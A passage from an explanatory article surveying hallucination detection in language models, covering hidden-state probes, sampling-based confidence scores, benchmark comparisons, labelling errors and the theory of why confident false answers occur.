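2. Label each reply 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Run the model over each question and reply, and record the hidden states at one layer. A reply usually has several tokens, so either average their hidden states or keep only the last one.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each number in the vector.
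5. For a new reply, record the hidden state at the same layer and apply the formula.

With weights w and a constant b, the confidence score for a hidden state h is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Suppose the vector had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, with weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and a constant of −0.2. The weighted sum is 0.2 − 0.6 + 1.4 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the score is 0.69.

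Fitting means choosing the w and b that minimise this quantity over the training replies, where yᵢ is the label of reply i:

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could memorise a training set of only a few thousand examples. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that, with the right penalty, this simple design did better than more complex ones, because the hidden states of right and wrong answers differed mainly in their averages.

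A trained probe adds almost no delay. On Ministral 8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues measured 31 milliseconds per claim for a single-layer probe and 30 for sequence probability.

### The main designs

**SAPLMA**, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, is the usual single-layer baseline. They trained a classifier on the hidden states of true and false statements, and Vazhentsev and colleagues put its accuracy at 60% to 80%. Two results reported for SAPLMA may come from different detectors, because Vazhentsev and colleagues fit a linear classifier to layer 16, while Liang and colleagues describe SAPLMA as a small neural network.

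**Semantic entropy probes** are trained without graded answers. For each training question, the developer samples several answers and computes their semantic entropy, then trains the probe to predict that entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. The trained probe can then estimate semantic entropy without sampling extra answers. Like sampling, it misses false answers that the model always repeats, because their semantic entropy is low. In question answering, Li and colleagues found that these probes matched SAPLMA on Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.81, but did worse on Llama 3.2 3B (0.66 compared with 0.76).

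**Contrast-consistent search**, by Burns and colleagues, doesn't need labels either. It pairs each statement with its opposite, such as the same question answered "Yes" and "No", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this loss small:

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Exactly one version is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to both, which has a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. But the loss is just as low if the probe gives 0.9 to the false version every time, and it could also be low if the probe tracks some other property that differs within the pairs. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the probe's average AUROC on question answering was only 0.54 to 0.62 across four models.

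**Uncertainty heads** score individual claims in long answers. *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where some of the developers work, describes them as small add-on networks with 10 to 20 million parameters. They use the raw scores behind the token probabilities and the model's attention, which shows how much each token draws on the prompt and on the model's own earlier text. Another language model labels the claims used for training. The heads were trained only on English, but beat other methods by 13% in German, 10% in Chinese and 9% in Russian.

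Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a ready-made head for Llama 3.1 8B on their nine datasets. On claims from long answers about obscure subjects, its AUROC of 0.742 was the highest of any method that used Llama, but on the other eight datasets it scored between 0.52 and 0.71. The test probably understates the head's performance, because it supplied each claim without the prompt or the full answer, which attention-based methods usually need.

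### INTRA, step by step

INTRA, the method that Vazhentsev and colleagues compared with web search, uses the hidden states of every token across a range of layers. To score a claim y with N tokens, it places the claim after the instruction "Generate true statement", as if the model had written it in reply, and records the hidden state hₗ(yᵢ) of each token i at each layer l.

The next step is to combine the tokens into one vector per layer. A learned vector θ determines how much each token counts:

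$$h_l(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{l,i}\, h_l(y_i), \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top h_l(y_i))}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\theta^\top h_l(y_k))}$$

If a claim has three tokens and the products θᵀh are 2, 0 and 0, the first token gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. A plain average would give each token a third, even if one was an important name or date and another was "the".

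A logistic regression with weights W then gives each layer's probability that the claim is true, where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the basic probe:

$$p_l(\text{true} \mid y) = \sigma(W^\top h_l(y))$$

These probabilities aren't directly comparable across layers. One layer's probabilities may all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, while another's run from 0.05 to 0.95. INTRA therefore applies quantile normalisation, written q, which uses each probability's rank to put all layers on a common scale. A claim that ranks near the top in both layers then gets about the same value from each.

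Finally, a linear regression combines the normalised scores from the set of middle layers, L:

$$\text{INTRA}(y) = \sum_{l \in L} \beta_l \, q\big(p_l(\text{true} \mid y)\big) + b$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, L contains layers 11 to 22. The researchers fit θ and W on one part of the training claims and the weights βₗ and b on the rest, so the regression learns how much weight to give each layer from claims that the layer's classifier wasn't trained on.

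### Why the middle layers?

Vazhentsev and colleagues trained INTRA on claims from PopQA and varied the layers it used. The table gives AUROC on new PopQA claims and the average over the eight other datasets:

| Layers of Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0.849 | 0.629 |
| 16 only | 0.872 | 0.728 |
| 11 to 22 | 0.893 | 0.762 |
| 13 to 19 | 0.888 | 0.766 |
| 24 to 32 | 0.867 | 0.657 |
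| All | 0.895 | 0.747 |

On PopQA, the choice of layers made little difference. It mattered much more on the other datasets, where the first and last layers did badly and combining several middle layers worked better than using layer 16 alone.

A likely explanation is that early layers mostly represent individual words. To judge "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", a model has to connect the city with the country, which takes several rounds of attention. The last layers mainly help select the next token, a task that has little to do with whether the claim is true.

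The best layer is not always near the middle, though. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got better results from later layers of Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.898 at 85% of the model's depth, compared with 0.741 at 20%. The best layer depends on the model and the task, so a developer has to search for it or combine several layers.

### How much do hidden states add?

Liang and colleagues (November 2026) ask what a detector loses by reading a model's output instead of its internal state. They list the possible signals in the order the model produces them: the updates from individual components, the hidden states, the token probabilities and the meanings of the answers. Each is derived from the one before, so no step adds information about the model's state, and some is lost along the way. For example, doubling every number in the final hidden state leaves the token probabilities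 unchanged, because the model rescales the vector before computing them.

To find out how much of the lost information matters, they trained probes to predict correctness, starting with the meanings of 20 sampled answers and adding the other signals one at a time. This table gives AUROC for the chat-trained versions of two models:

| Signals available to the probe | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B |
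|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| Also hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| Also component updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 |

Hidden states added 0.02 to 0.04 for Qwen and less than 0.01 for Llama. The version of Qwen without chat training also gained less than 0.01, so the larger gain may be related to how chat training changes the hidden states. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, almost none of the signals added anything.

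These gains are on top of 20 sampled answers, which an operator would have to pay to generate. A probe that reads only hidden states could be the better choice if it does nearly as well from one answer, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

Hidden states made a bigger difference on the questions where Qwen was most confident than they did on average, although every probe was worse at detecting errors on those questions. Hidden states may therefore help detect some of the confident errors that sampling misses.

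### What has the probe learned?

A probe can score well because the hidden states reflect the right answer, because they reflect uncertainty, or just because the wrong answers in the training data look different from the right ones.

The first possibility would be the most valuable, because a probe could then catch errors that the model repeats every time. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model may encode the correct answer internally while writing a wrong one. Liang and colleagues' result on questions where the model was confident fits this idea, but their probe could also have learned which subjects the model tends to get wrong. Artem Shelmanov, the lead developer of uncertainty heads, told MBZUAI that detectors based on hidden states tend to memorise topics in this way, which was one reason his team used attention instead.

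There is also evidence that probes pick up uncertainty. When Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained models to predict their own accuracy, their predictions on unfamiliar subjects mostly followed how consistently a model chose an answer, whether or not the answer was right.

Surface features such as wording are a problem in datasets where the false answers don't come from the model under test, such as HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval just by comparing the words of the false and reference answers. This doesn't prove that probes rely on wording, because a real detector wouldn't have the reference answer. The results from their own probe, DRIFT, are more convincing. DRIFT reads how hidden states change between layers, and it scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

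*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found an even larger drop. A direction learned from matched pairs of right and wrong answers separated such pairs with an AUROC of 0.943 but scored 0.477, no better than guessing, on answers the model generated itself. A probe meant for real use should therefore be trained on the model's own answers. Researchers studying financial questions have also trained the same probe on a network with random weights as a control. Such a network has learned no facts, so whatever the probe can still predict must come from the text.

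### Performance on unfamiliar data

Vazhentsev and colleagues trained all their probes on PopQA claims and kept the people, places and question templates in the test claims separate. The table compares AUROC on PopQA with the average over the other eight datasets, again for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Trained on PopQA? | PopQA | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.886 | 0.679 |
| INTRA | Yes | 0.893 | 0.762 |
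| Sequence probability | No | 0.782 | 0.708 |
| The model's own verdict | No | 0.728 | 0.749 |

Some of the drop may be due to harder datasets, since sequence probability also fell. But SAPLMA went from well ahead of sequence probability to slightly behind it, so much of its advantage was specific to PopQA. INTRA held up better and kept a small lead over simply asking Llama for a verdict. With the other two models, the verdict did better than INTRA on unfamiliar datasets, averaging 0.730 to INTRA's 0.711 with Ministral 8B and 0.700 to 0.676 with Phi-4-mini. INTRA's narrow lead over the verdict in those two models' overall averages therefore depends on PopQA.

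Hussain and Kantarcioglu found the same weakness with Llama 3.3 70B. When they trained DRIFT on HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields, it scored 0.80 on new HaluBench answers and between 0.48 and 0.60 on five other datasets.

Better probe designs don't necessarily help with questions unlike those in the training data either. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) adds trainable vectors to the prompt, which makes the hidden states easier for a probe to classify. On Qwen3 models, it reports its main gain over linear probes for questions like those in the training data.

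### What an operator needs

In practice, an operator can build a probe only for a model with downloadable weights. The provider of a closed model could run a probe itself and return the score to customers with each answer.

The operator also needs labelled answers, preferably to the kind of question users will ask. A language model can label the answers, as one does for uncertainty heads, but the probe may then learn that model's mistakes.

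A probe has to be trained separately for each model. Even if two models have activation vectors of the same length, the 500th number in one has no fixed relation to the 500th number in the other, so the probe's learned weights don't transfer.

Another option is to have an open "observer" model read the finished text and probe the observer's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this for answers based on a supplied document, including answers by closed models. Each probe works with only one observer, layer and numerical precision, so even compressing the observer to save memory could require retraining the probe. Extracting the hidden states for a new observer takes less than an hour on a single data-centre chip. But these probes test whether the document supports the answer. When a model answers from memory, the observer's hidden states reflect what the observer has learned, which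 may differ from what the answering model has learned.

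## How do the methods compare on the same tests?

Results from different studies are hard to compare because the models, questions and labels differ. Two studies avoid much of this problem by each running the main kinds of detector on the same answers. One is OpenHalDet, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published in June 2026. The other is the 2025 study in which Bouchard and Chauhan, of the healthcare company CVS Health, introduced their software toolkit, uqlm. Semantic entropy is among the best scores in the uqlm study but among the worst in OpenHalDet.

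### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on answers from four small open models. Each model answered every question once, then five more times at a temperature of 1 for the detectors that need sampled answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. Eight of the 17 datasets test question answering, and these are the average AUROCs on those eight for some of the detectors:

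| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND (trained probe) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with an entailment model | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
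| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

A trained probe scores highest for every model. Among the detectors that need no training, perplexity does best on the Llama models and P(True) does best on the Qwen models, so changing models may also require changing detectors.

Detectors that read a model's activations don't always score higher than those that read only text. For Llama 3.1 8B, both groups averaged 0.70 on question answering. The eight detectors that read activations ranged from 0.56 for contrast-consistent search to 0.82 for PRISM, another trained probe.

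The methods also differ greatly in speed. In a timing test with Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity took 4.5 seconds to score up to 100 answers, stated confidence took 11 and P(True) took 174. Most detectors that sample five extra answers took about 435 seconds or more.

Results on other tasks varied even more. SAPLMA scored between 0.86 and 0.93 at spotting wrong calls to software tools, but no detector scored above 0.70 on one-sentence news summaries. Some test sets are also tiny. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B, and perplexity's score of 0.53 there has a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.77.

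The benchmark also makes weak detectors look better than they are. Li and colleagues use the test set itself to decide whether a high or a low value of each score indicates an error, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5. A detector with an AUROC of 0.45, which ranks answers slightly backwards, therefore scores 0.55. In practice, an operator has to choose the direction before knowing which answers are wrong.

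### Answers from memory and answers from a passage

The average over eight datasets mixes two different tasks. TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, give the model only a question. SQuAD v2, HotpotQA, CoQA and HaluEval-QA also supply text to answer from. This table separates them, using the benchmark's results for each dataset averaged over the four models:

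| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | With a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with an entailment model | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

On TriviaQA, the test closest to ordinary factual recall, SelfCheckGPT nearly matches the trained probe even though it uses no graded answers. On multiple-choice questions, perplexity does as well as the probe. P(True) comes close to the probe when the model has a passage to read, perhaps because the model can compare its answer with the text.

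The HotpotQA results for Qwen3 8B are weak evidence. They are all multiples of 1/128, as they would be if each AUROC were based on only 64 pairs of correct and wrong answers. P(True) scored 0.97 on this test, but leaving that score out would lower the method's average in the last column by only about 0.01.

TruthfulQA consists of questions likely to make a model repeat common misconceptions. The probe's lead is largest on this test and seems too large to be chance. On 154 test answers from Llama 3.2 3B, the 95% interval was 0.68 to 0.82 for the probe, SAPLMA, and 0.46 to 0.64 for perplexity. But the probe had trained on other TruthfulQA questions, so it may have learned to recognise trick questions.

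Li and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on seven datasets. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA scored 0.87, P(True) 0.86 and stated confidence 0.80. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.72, down from 0.92 with Llama 3.1 8B. A ranking from small models may therefore not hold for a larger one, even in the same family.

### How much do probes gain from familiar questions?

OpenHalDet trains each probe on 60% of a dataset and tests it on another 20% of the same dataset. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, the training set has about 5,900 graded answers. Perplexity and P(True) use none. The comparison is fair for an operator who has thousands of graded answers to similar questions, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of questions, because the benchmark never trains a probe on one dataset and tests it on another. Vazhentsev and colleagues ran such a test, in which SAPLMA lost its lead and scored slightly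 below sequence probability.

Trained probes can also lose their advantage when they have few graded answers to learn from. The timing test used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, so the probes had about 60 for training. SAPLMA averaged 0.58 and perplexity 0.77. In the full benchmark, for the same model and datasets, SAPLMA averaged 0.72 and perplexity 0.67. Perplexity needs no training, so its change of 0.10 shows how noisy the small test is. Even so, SAPLMA's drop of 0.14 suggests that 60 graded answers are too few.

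### Does combining scores help?

Bouchard and Chauhan combine several detectors in an ensemble, a weighted average of their confidence scores:

$$s(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Suppose an answer gets 0.9 for agreement among samples, 0.4 for its least likely token and 1 from a model acting as judge. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined score is 0.54 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.76.

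An operator needs a set of graded answers to choose the weights. The operator can either find the weights that give the highest AUROC on those answers and then choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, or search for the weights and threshold together that give the highest F1. The researchers divided their graded answers into five parts, tuned on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part.

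They took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and sampled 15 extra answers to each question. The models were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both long since superseded. The table gives F1 for Gemini, with the best score of each kind:

| Benchmark | Sampled answers | Token probabilities | Model as judge | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (science exams) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
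| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (famous and obscure subjects) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

F1 here measures how well a detector finds correct answers, not false ones. It combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the detector accepts. Accepting every answer gives an F1 of 2a/(1 + a), where a is the model's accuracy. Gemini got 28% of the NQ-Open questions and 70% of the SVAMP questions right, so accepting every answer would score 0.44 and 0.82. The judge's F1 of 0.60 on SVAMP is therefore worse than using no detector.

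Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that the ensemble typically beats its components. It beats most of them, but outscores the best one only on GSM8K. It ties with the best one on AI2-ARC and NQ-Open and loses on the other three tests. The loss is clearest on PopQA, where the ensemble scored 0.49 and semantic entropy scored 0.53.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the ensemble, because nobody knows which single score will be best until the test is over. But an operator with graded answers could use them to choose a single score too. The ensemble could also have matched the best single score by giving it all the weight. It did worse on new answers, which suggests that the weights fitted the tuning answers too closely or that the search missed the best weights. In the later study by Chauhan and colleagues, however, the best combination beat the best single score by 0.03 AUROC for GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

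The toolkit's single scores were still useful. On NQ-Open, keeping only the answers that the best sampling score rated above 0.6 raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.63. But this meant discarding more than half of the answers. Only 28% of all answers were correct, so a kept set that was 63% correct can have been at most 44% of the total (0.28 / 0.63). Of the kept answers, 37% were still wrong.

### Why does semantic entropy lead in some studies and trail in others?

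In the uqlm study, semantic entropy was the best sampling score on four of the six benchmarks. Its AUROC on SVAMP was 0.88, but in OpenHalDet it scored between 0.50 and 0.69 on the same dataset, depending on the model.

The two studies used different models, but results can conflict even with the same one. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, also tested Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini as the labeller, and got the opposite ranking:

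| Study | Sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Janiak and colleagues | 10 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The number of samples may explain part of the change but not all of it, because perplexity uses no samples and still changed by 0.12. In SelfCheckGPT's tests, cutting the samples from 20 to 4 made little difference, although that method compares answers differently. No study in this comparison varies only the number of samples.

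A more likely cause is that OpenHalDet weights each sample in proportion to the probability of its whole text, which shrinks with every token. Suppose five sampled answers all have different meanings. One is a single word with a probability of 0.4, and the others are sentences with a probability of 0.001 each. The single word gets 99% of the weight, so the entropy is only 0.07 and the model looks almost certain. If every answer counted equally, as in the uqlm study, the entropy would be at its maximum of log 5, or 1.61. Some versions of semantic entropy correct the probabilities for length, which reduces this problem.

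Long answers also tend to end up in separate groups even when they agree. OpenHalDet uses step-by-step reasoning prompts for arithmetic problems, which could explain much of the gap on SVAMP.

The labels differ too. Li and colleagues exclude cases where the model declines to answer, while Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations. If a model declines in the same confident words every time, either detector will give it a high confidence score, which counts as a mistake under Janiak and colleagues' labels.

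Perplexity has weaknesses too. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chauhan and colleagues found that token probabilities were little better than guessing, while agreement among answers still worked well. At most, these results support preferring a particular version of a score for a particular model, with answers of a similar length.

### When the labels are wrong

An AUROC is only as good as the labels behind it. Many studies label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If an answer has m words, the reference has n, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has L, the usual form of the score is:

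$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

A common rule counts an answer as correct if this score is above 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Taylor Hackford". The true answer "The film came out in 1997 and its director was Taylor Hackford" has 12 words and shares two with the reference, so it scores 4/14, or 0.29, and is marked wrong. The false answer "Taylor Swift" scores 2/4, or 0.50, and is marked correct.

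Janiak and colleagues had three people grade each of 200 answers by Mistral 7B. GPT-4o-mini's labels scored 0.72 for agreement with the human grades and ROUGE-L's scored 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random sample.

They then scored the same detectors with both kinds of label. The table gives AUROC averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, without passages. EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of sampled answers spread.

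| Detector | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |

EigenScore beats semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE-L labels but loses to it on both with the better labels. The largest drop under the better labels was in perplexity's score on NQ-Open with Mistral, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a fall of 45.9%, but it divides the change by the new score. As a share of the old score, the fall is 31%. Some scores rose for Llama on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy went from 0.769 to 0.832 and perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789.

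Better labels are still not perfect. Li and colleagues describe their own GPT-4o-mini labels as a scalable substitute for human judgement, without human certification.

### When length affects both the score and the label

Labelling errors do less harm if they are random. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens when the errors have nothing to do with the detector's score. If a is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, their result simplifies to:

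$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

If a and b are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 scores 0.66. Both scores are too low, but the better detector still scores higher.

The ranking can change when the same property of an answer affects both the score and the label. Length is the clearest example. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong, even correct ones, and sequence probability gives long answers low confidence. When a long, correct answer gets low confidence and is mislabeled as wrong, the test counts it as a success for the detector.

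Santilli and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice. They compared eight confidence scores under seven ways of labelling the answers, using four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. The ranking of the scores changed with the labels. Treating longer answers as less reliable did about as well as real detectors when the labels were based on word overlap or text similarity. It came last when a language model judged the answers. Language-model judges agreed best with human grades on a set of 450 answers.

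Janiak and colleagues found that length stayed useful even with GPT-4o-mini's labels. These are their AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

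The different prompts may explain the conflict. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary. Janiak and colleagues also asked for concise answers, but their models often ignored the instruction, and the false answers tended to be longer. Length can therefore help identify errors in some settings, but it is a poor basis for a detector because a change of prompt could remove the difference. A new detector still needs to outperform length alone to show that it measures anything more.

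EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. That fits with EigenScore's large drop when the labels improved.

When a language model labels the answers, its labels can share a bias with the confidence scores. If the same model produces both, it may mark a false answer correct and also give it high confidence, and the test will count this as a success. Santilli and colleagues warn about this and recommend checking any model labeller against human grades before using it on a new task.

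A related problem is that trained probes can learn the labeller's mistakes. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini labels both the training and the test answers. If it regularly rejects a certain kind of correct answer, a probe can learn to reject it too and be scored as right. Perplexity and P(True) can't learn this because they aren't trained on the labels. Nobody has measured how much of the probes' lead comes from this effect, but human grades for a sample of the test answers would show it.

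## Which false answers do confidence scores miss, and why?

Most confidence scores measure how sure a model is of its answer. They can detect errors because missing knowledge often makes a model both unsure and wrong. When an error has another cause, the model may be sure of its false answer, and the score will then be high.

### Why uncertainty tracks error

Suppose a model never saw a person's birthday in training. No general rule predicts birthdays, so a good predictor has to spread its probability over the whole year. Whatever date it writes is probably wrong, and it will probably write a different one if asked again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

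An earlier paper, Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimates how often a model must make errors like this. It uses a result from statistics: the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If many facts appear only once in the training data, many similar facts probably don't appear at all. Let M be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents, n. With at least 99% probability:

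$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{true facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If half of the facts about who ate what for lunch appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of its statements about lunches.

The result assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. It covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the training data.

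Calibration is also an assumption, and a miscalibrated model can make fewer errors. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) reduced hallucination by miscalibrating models so that they concentrated probability on well-learned facts.

Kalai and Nachum's paper extends the argument to prompts and to other kinds of error. It compares writing an answer with a simpler task, classifying answers as valid or wrong when half of the examples are valid and half are random errors. The model acts as the classifier, accepting any answer whose probability is above a fixed threshold. If it misclassifies a share m of the examples, then:

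$$\text{error rate} \ge 2m - \frac{\text{most valid answers to any prompt}}{\text{fewest wrong answers to any prompt}} - \delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the model misclassifies 10% of the examples, its rate of wrong answers must be at least 19.5% minus δ. This bound also assumes error-free training data, and it is weak when there are few possible wrong answers.

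Both results are about base models, which are trained only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". They also reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theory explains why uncertainty is a useful signal, but doesn't guarantee that the signal stays reliable in a finished chatbot.

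### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks reward guessing instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should decline.

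Guesses are the errors that closed-book detectors are best placed to catch.

### Three causes of confident errors

**The model learned a falsehood.** If thousands of web pages repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, a model can learn it as firmly as a true statement. The theory above doesn't cover this case. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as anything in the distribution the training documents come from, so a common myth would count as one. An outdated fact, such as a profit figure that a company has since corrected, has the same effect. Token probabilities, repeated answers and self-assessment are likely to support the false answer. A probe trained on similar questions might still detect it, and so might a second model, unless it learned the same myth.

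**The model can produce the right answer but gives a wrong one.** In *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt also told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Sampling more answers to the same prompt may repeat the mistake, but changing the wording can bring back the right answer. Probes can also detect many of these errors.

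**The model makes the same reasoning mistake each time.** Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although there is only one, probably because it processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than individual letters. Comparing the answers would reveal some disagreement between the 2s and 3s, but none if the model had answered 2 every time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and counted correctly. For errors like this, having a model work through the problem before judging the answer can help.

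### Errors that appear in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, they called the error self-consistent. They then measured how well different detectors separated self-consistent errors from correct answers, and did the same for the other errors.

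The table averages their AUROCs over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
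| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the researchers selected errors on which the model's answers agreed, so the other rows are more informative. Token probability is barely better than guessing, while P(True) is still somewhat useful. Probes do best, even on a dataset they weren't trained on, although they too are worse at detecting repeated errors.

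The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A larger second model may also help because it knows more. When Qwen2.5 72B checked SciQ answers from the 7B version, the best combination of the two models did not use the smaller one's activations.

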